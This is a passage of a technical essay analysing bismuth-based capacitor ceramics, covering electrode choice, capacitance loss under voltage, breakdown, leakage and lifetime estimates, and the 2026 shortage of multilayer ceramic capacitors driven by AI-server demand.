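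Bismuth oxide is much less stable. At the same temperature, the pure oxide turns into metal once the oxygen pressure falls below roughly 5 × 10⁻⁵ atmospheres, about 10,000 times the pressure at which nickel oxidizes. No atmosphere suits both. Adjusting the gas would not help much in any case, because the two materials touch and can react directly:

Bi₂O₃ + 3Ni → 2Bi + 3NiO.

Bismuth inside a perovskite is harder to reduce than bismuth in the pure oxide. The limiting pressure varies as the two-thirds power of the oxide's activity, which is its effective concentration. Lowering the limit by a factor of 10,000 would require the activity in the crystal to be a millionth of its value in the pure oxide, which seems unlikely. The metal that forms also tends to dissolve in the nickel, which drives the reduction further.

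Bismuth melts at 271°C, so at firing temperature it is a liquid that can break up the electrodes or run along grain boundaries and short-circuit the layers. The remaining ceramic is deficient in bismuth and oxygen, so it leaks current. SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 will have this problem if they contain bismuth, as their names suggest.

There are several known ways round it, none of them free:

| Approach | How it avoids the problem | Main cost |
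|---|---|---|
| Platinum or palladium electrodes | The metal survives firing in air | Very expensive metal |
| Silver–palladium electrodes | Same, with less palladium | An alloy with 30% palladium starts to melt at about 1,150°C, so the ceramic must sinter below that |
| Silver-rich electrodes and a sintering aid | A glass or other additive lowers the firing temperature below silver's melting point of 962°C | The additive usually lowers the dielectric constant, and silver can diffuse into the ceramic |
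| Copper electrodes | Copper tolerates more oxygen than nickel | Copper melts at 1,085°C, and the safe range of oxygen pressure is very narrow |
| Cold sintering | Pressure and a little liquid densify the powder below about 300°C | Slow pressing, leftover material between grains, little experience in mass production |
| A ceramic without bismuth | Nothing for the nickel to reduce | A different material, and a new search |

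The capacitor that Song and colleagues built has 49 electrodes, each 16 mm² in area and 3 µm thick, or 2.35 mm³ of metal in total. That much platinum weighs about 50 milligrams and costs more than a dollar, while the same volume of nickel weighs 21 milligrams and costs a small fraction of a cent. A dollar of metal might be acceptable in a sensor for a deep well, but not in a phone, which contains hundreds of capacitors that typically cost a cent or less each.

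In principle, copper looks like the best compromise. At 1,000°C, copper oxidizes above an oxygen pressure of about a millionth of an atmosphere, and pure bismuth oxide decomposes below roughly the same pressure. Bismuth is more stable in a perovskite, so there might be a usable range of oxygen pressures in which both the copper and the ceramic survive. But the binder has to burn off with very little oxygen, and any carbon it leaves can reduce bismuth oxide. The ceramic would also need to reach full density at least 50 degrees below copper's melting point. Without sintering temperatures for SNBTS1 and SNBTS2, it is hard to say how far they are from meeting that requirement.

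A search could account for electrodes from the start by excluding bismuth, as Brown and colleagues did, or by adding a limit on firing temperature to the target. Excluding bismuth would probably have removed SNBT and both tin-containing ceramics from the list.

### Capacitance under a steady voltage

Several properties that determine whether a capacitor is useful depend on the electric field inside its thin layers, and testing a thick disc with a small alternating voltage does not measure them. Of these, the loss of capacitance under a steady voltage probably surprises circuit designers most. An undamaged capacitor sold as 10 µF may behave like a 4 µF one once the circuit is switched on, so the supply voltage it was meant to smooth starts to ripple.

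Song and colleagues measured a capacitance of 348 nanofarads (nF) at room temperature with no steady voltage, and a drop of about 70% at 200 volts. That leaves

348 × (1 − 0.70) = 104 nF.

A designer who needed 348 nF at 200 volts would have to use more than three of these capacitors. The field across each 40 µm layer was 200 / 40 = 5 volts per micrometre, which is not extreme. A layer 1 µm thick reaches the same field at 5 volts.

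This figure is high because the researchers designed the part to be tunable, so that a circuit can adjust its capacitance with a voltage. Still, ordinary high-capacitance X5R and X7R parts in small cases commonly lose half their capacitance or more at the rated voltage, a loss that their temperature codes do not limit.

Thicker layers reduce the percentage loss but are not a remedy. The earlier relation between field and polarization, E = a(T − T₀)P + bP³, gives a rough idea. If its constants are set so that the loss is 70% at 5 volts per micrometre, the loss at 2.5 is about 51%. Replacing the 48 layers with 24 of twice the thickness would halve the field, but it would also cut the capacitance without bias to a quarter, or 87 nF. At 200 volts, 43 nF would remain, less than half of what the thinner layers give. (The relation ignores the turning of domains, which Song and colleagues consider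 the main cause of the drop.)

As separate pellets, the eight ceramics had peak dielectric constants above 5,500. Working backwards from the capacitor's 348 nF with the formula for a stack of layers gives an average constant of only about 2,050. Some of the gap is expected because the eight peaks lie at different temperatures. The rest may come from the very small grains in the layers, 50 to 200 nanometres across, or from stress between the layers. Mixing eight compositions also did not make the capacitor stable enough for X7R, since its capacitance fell noticeably at temperatures below -15°C and steeply above 75°C.

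When the dielectric constant falls under an electric field, the capacitor also stores less energy. Wang and colleagues reproduce commercial figures from 1990 that include the energy stored at 1,000 volts. A C0G material, a type whose dielectric constant is low and nearly independent of the field, stored 0.88 joules per cubic centimetre, close to the 0.97 that its constant of 75 implies. An X7R material with a constant of 1,800 and layers 20 µm thick stored 4.82, about a quarter of the 19.9 it would have stored if the constant had stayed at 1,800.

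### Breakdown, leakage and lifetime

When a layer breaks down, a narrow channel through the ceramic melts or cracks and the capacitor short-circuits, which can start a fire in a power supply. Manufacturers commonly test low-voltage parts for a few seconds at 2.5 times the rated voltage, so a layer 1 µm thick in a 10-volt part must withstand 25 volts per micrometre.

Thin layers generally withstand stronger fields. The 1990 figures for X7R materials rise from 30 volts per micrometre at a thickness of 38 µm to 40 at 30 µm and 90 at 20 µm. A later compilation that Wang and colleagues cite found that breakdown strength varies roughly as one over the square root of thickness. Scaling from the 38 µm layer, that rule gives only 41 volts per micrometre at 20 µm, so the commercial materials must have differed in quality as well as thickness. The rule gives 185 at 1 µm, but I would not trust it there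 either, because a pore half a micrometre wide, which hardly matters in a 38 µm layer, takes up half the thickness of a 1 µm layer.

The dielectric's area matters as much as its thickness. Suppose every 10,000 mm² of dielectric contains one fatal flaw on average. A laboratory disc 10 mm across, with an area of 79 mm², would contain such a flaw less than 1% of the time. A chip with 1,000 layers of 1 mm² each would contain at least one about 10% of the time, which is too high a failure rate for mass production.

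Leakage is a slower problem. A capacitor with poor insulation drains the battery and warms up, which increases the leakage and may end in a short circuit. Data sheets often specify the product of insulation resistance and capacitance, because the dimensions cancel out:

RC = ρ ε₀ εr,

where ρ is the resistivity of the ceramic. The result is a time, roughly how long the capacitor takes to lose most of its charge through its own dielectric. A common minimum is 500 seconds at 25°C, with about a tenth of that allowed at the highest rated temperature. For a dielectric constant of 3,000, 500 seconds requires a resistivity of about 2 × 10¹² ohm-centimetres. The plain bismuth sodium strontium titanates in TDK's patent would manage very roughly 5 to 55 seconds at 150°C, which is at or below the limit for hot parts. Tin would have to improve on that, or another additive would.

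Finally, the capacitor has to last. A typical test keeps a batch of capacitors at their highest rated temperature for 1,000 hours, with up to twice the rated voltage across them. Empty oxygen sites carry a positive charge, so they drift towards the negative electrode and pile up there. The insulation resistance holds steady for a long time, then drops, and the part fails. In barium titanate capacitors, manufacturers slow the drift by adding rare earths such as dysprosium. Cheon and colleagues say that manufacturers generally add these as a powder.

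Engineers convert the test into an expected life with an empirical formula:

t(use) / t(test) = (V(test) / V(use))ⁿ × exp[(Eₐ / k)(1/T(use) − 1/T(test))],

where n is usually about 3, k is Boltzmann's constant, temperatures are absolute, and Eₐ is an energy that measures how strongly heat speeds up the failure. Take a part that survives 1,000 hours at 125°C and twice its rated voltage, and then works at 85°C and its rated voltage. With an Eₐ of 1.1 electronvolts, a reasonable value for barium titanate, the voltage contributes a factor of 8 and the temperature a factor of 36. The expected life is at least 287,000 hours, or 33 years.

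If Eₐ were 0.7 electronvolts, the same test would guarantee only about 9 years. Oxygen moves easily in sodium bismuth titanate that is short of bismuth, so the Eₐ for barium titanate may well be wrong for the Seoul ceramics. Measuring the correct value would require testing layered parts at several temperatures and voltages until they fail.

### The shortage of September 2026

In September 2026, capacitor makers had little trouble selling the capacitors they could make for AI servers. Kim Young-ho (2026), in *'AI 시장 힘주는' 日 무라타, MLCC 생산능력 확충 추진*, an article in a South Korean electronics newspaper, reports that one rack of AI servers can hold up to 600,000 multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs), and that an AI server uses more than ten times as many as an ordinary server. The processors draw large currents that change abruptly, and nearby capacitors supply the extra current until the power supply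 catches up.

Server makers therefore want compact, high-capacitance parts that can run hot around the clock for years. They worry about reliability largely because there are so many parts. If each capacitor had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in any given hour, a rack with 600,000 of them would have a failure every ten weeks on average. The business is profitable because few companies can make parts that are good enough.

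Delivery times show where the shortage lies. These are from Lee Hyung-doo (2026), in *AI 서버 수요에 MLCC 납기 양극화…고사양 제품 10개월 임박*:

| Type of part | Delivery time, July or August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most ordinary MLCCs | 14 to 18 weeks |
| High-capacitance or high-voltage parts in general | 15 to 20 weeks |
| Parts for servers, from Murata or Samsung Electro-Mechanics | More than 20 weeks |
| Murata parts of 1 µF and above | Up to 30 weeks, from 24 in June |
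| Some Samsung Electro-Mechanics parts | 40 weeks or more |

Buyers responded by signing longer contracts. Jang Kyung-yoon (2026) reports in *삼성전기, MLCC도 '장기계약'…AI 수요로 부품사업 성장* that Samsung Electro-Mechanics signed a one-year contract in June to supply AI-server MLCCs, which is rare in a business that normally takes short orders. According to Kim Young-ho, the company's long-term contracts since May for these parts and silicon capacitors are worth 3.32 trillion won.

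Manufacturers were buying equipment and reserving factory sites. Murata planned to spend about 80 billion yen over the two years to 2027 and raise its MLCC capacity by more than 20%. It also told customers it would stop making some parts in nine product series, with final orders in March 2028. Jie (2026), in *AI boom gives Samsung pricing power as MLCC supply tightens*, notes that Murata has not said the freed capacity will go to AI servers. Prices were rising even though demand for phones and computers was weak.

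A new dielectric would not ease this shortage. The industry lacked production lines that could make demanding parts with good yields. A new ceramic would need the same casting, stacking and firing equipment, plus months or years of process development. If it contained bismuth, it would also need different electrodes and probably separate furnaces. Lee reports that new capacity expected in the last quarter of 2026 was slipping to 2027, but it will probably still arrive well before a material that was at the laboratory stage in August 2026.

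A better material could ease supply in the longer run. If it had twice the dielectric constant of today's X7R ceramics at the working voltage, and its layers were as thin and reliable, each part would need half as many layers and a factory could make more parts with the same machines. Heat stability alone would not have this effect. It might be most valuable in cars, but supply was not tightest there. In August, one distributor listed delivery times of 8 to 20 weeks or more for automotive parts and described the outlook as stable.

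In September 2025, the capacitor maker Samsung Electro-Mechanics (2025) set up a joint research centre with Seoul National University to work on MLCC materials, involving professors from Jang's department. Neither the centre nor the company appears in the announcement of the new ceramics.
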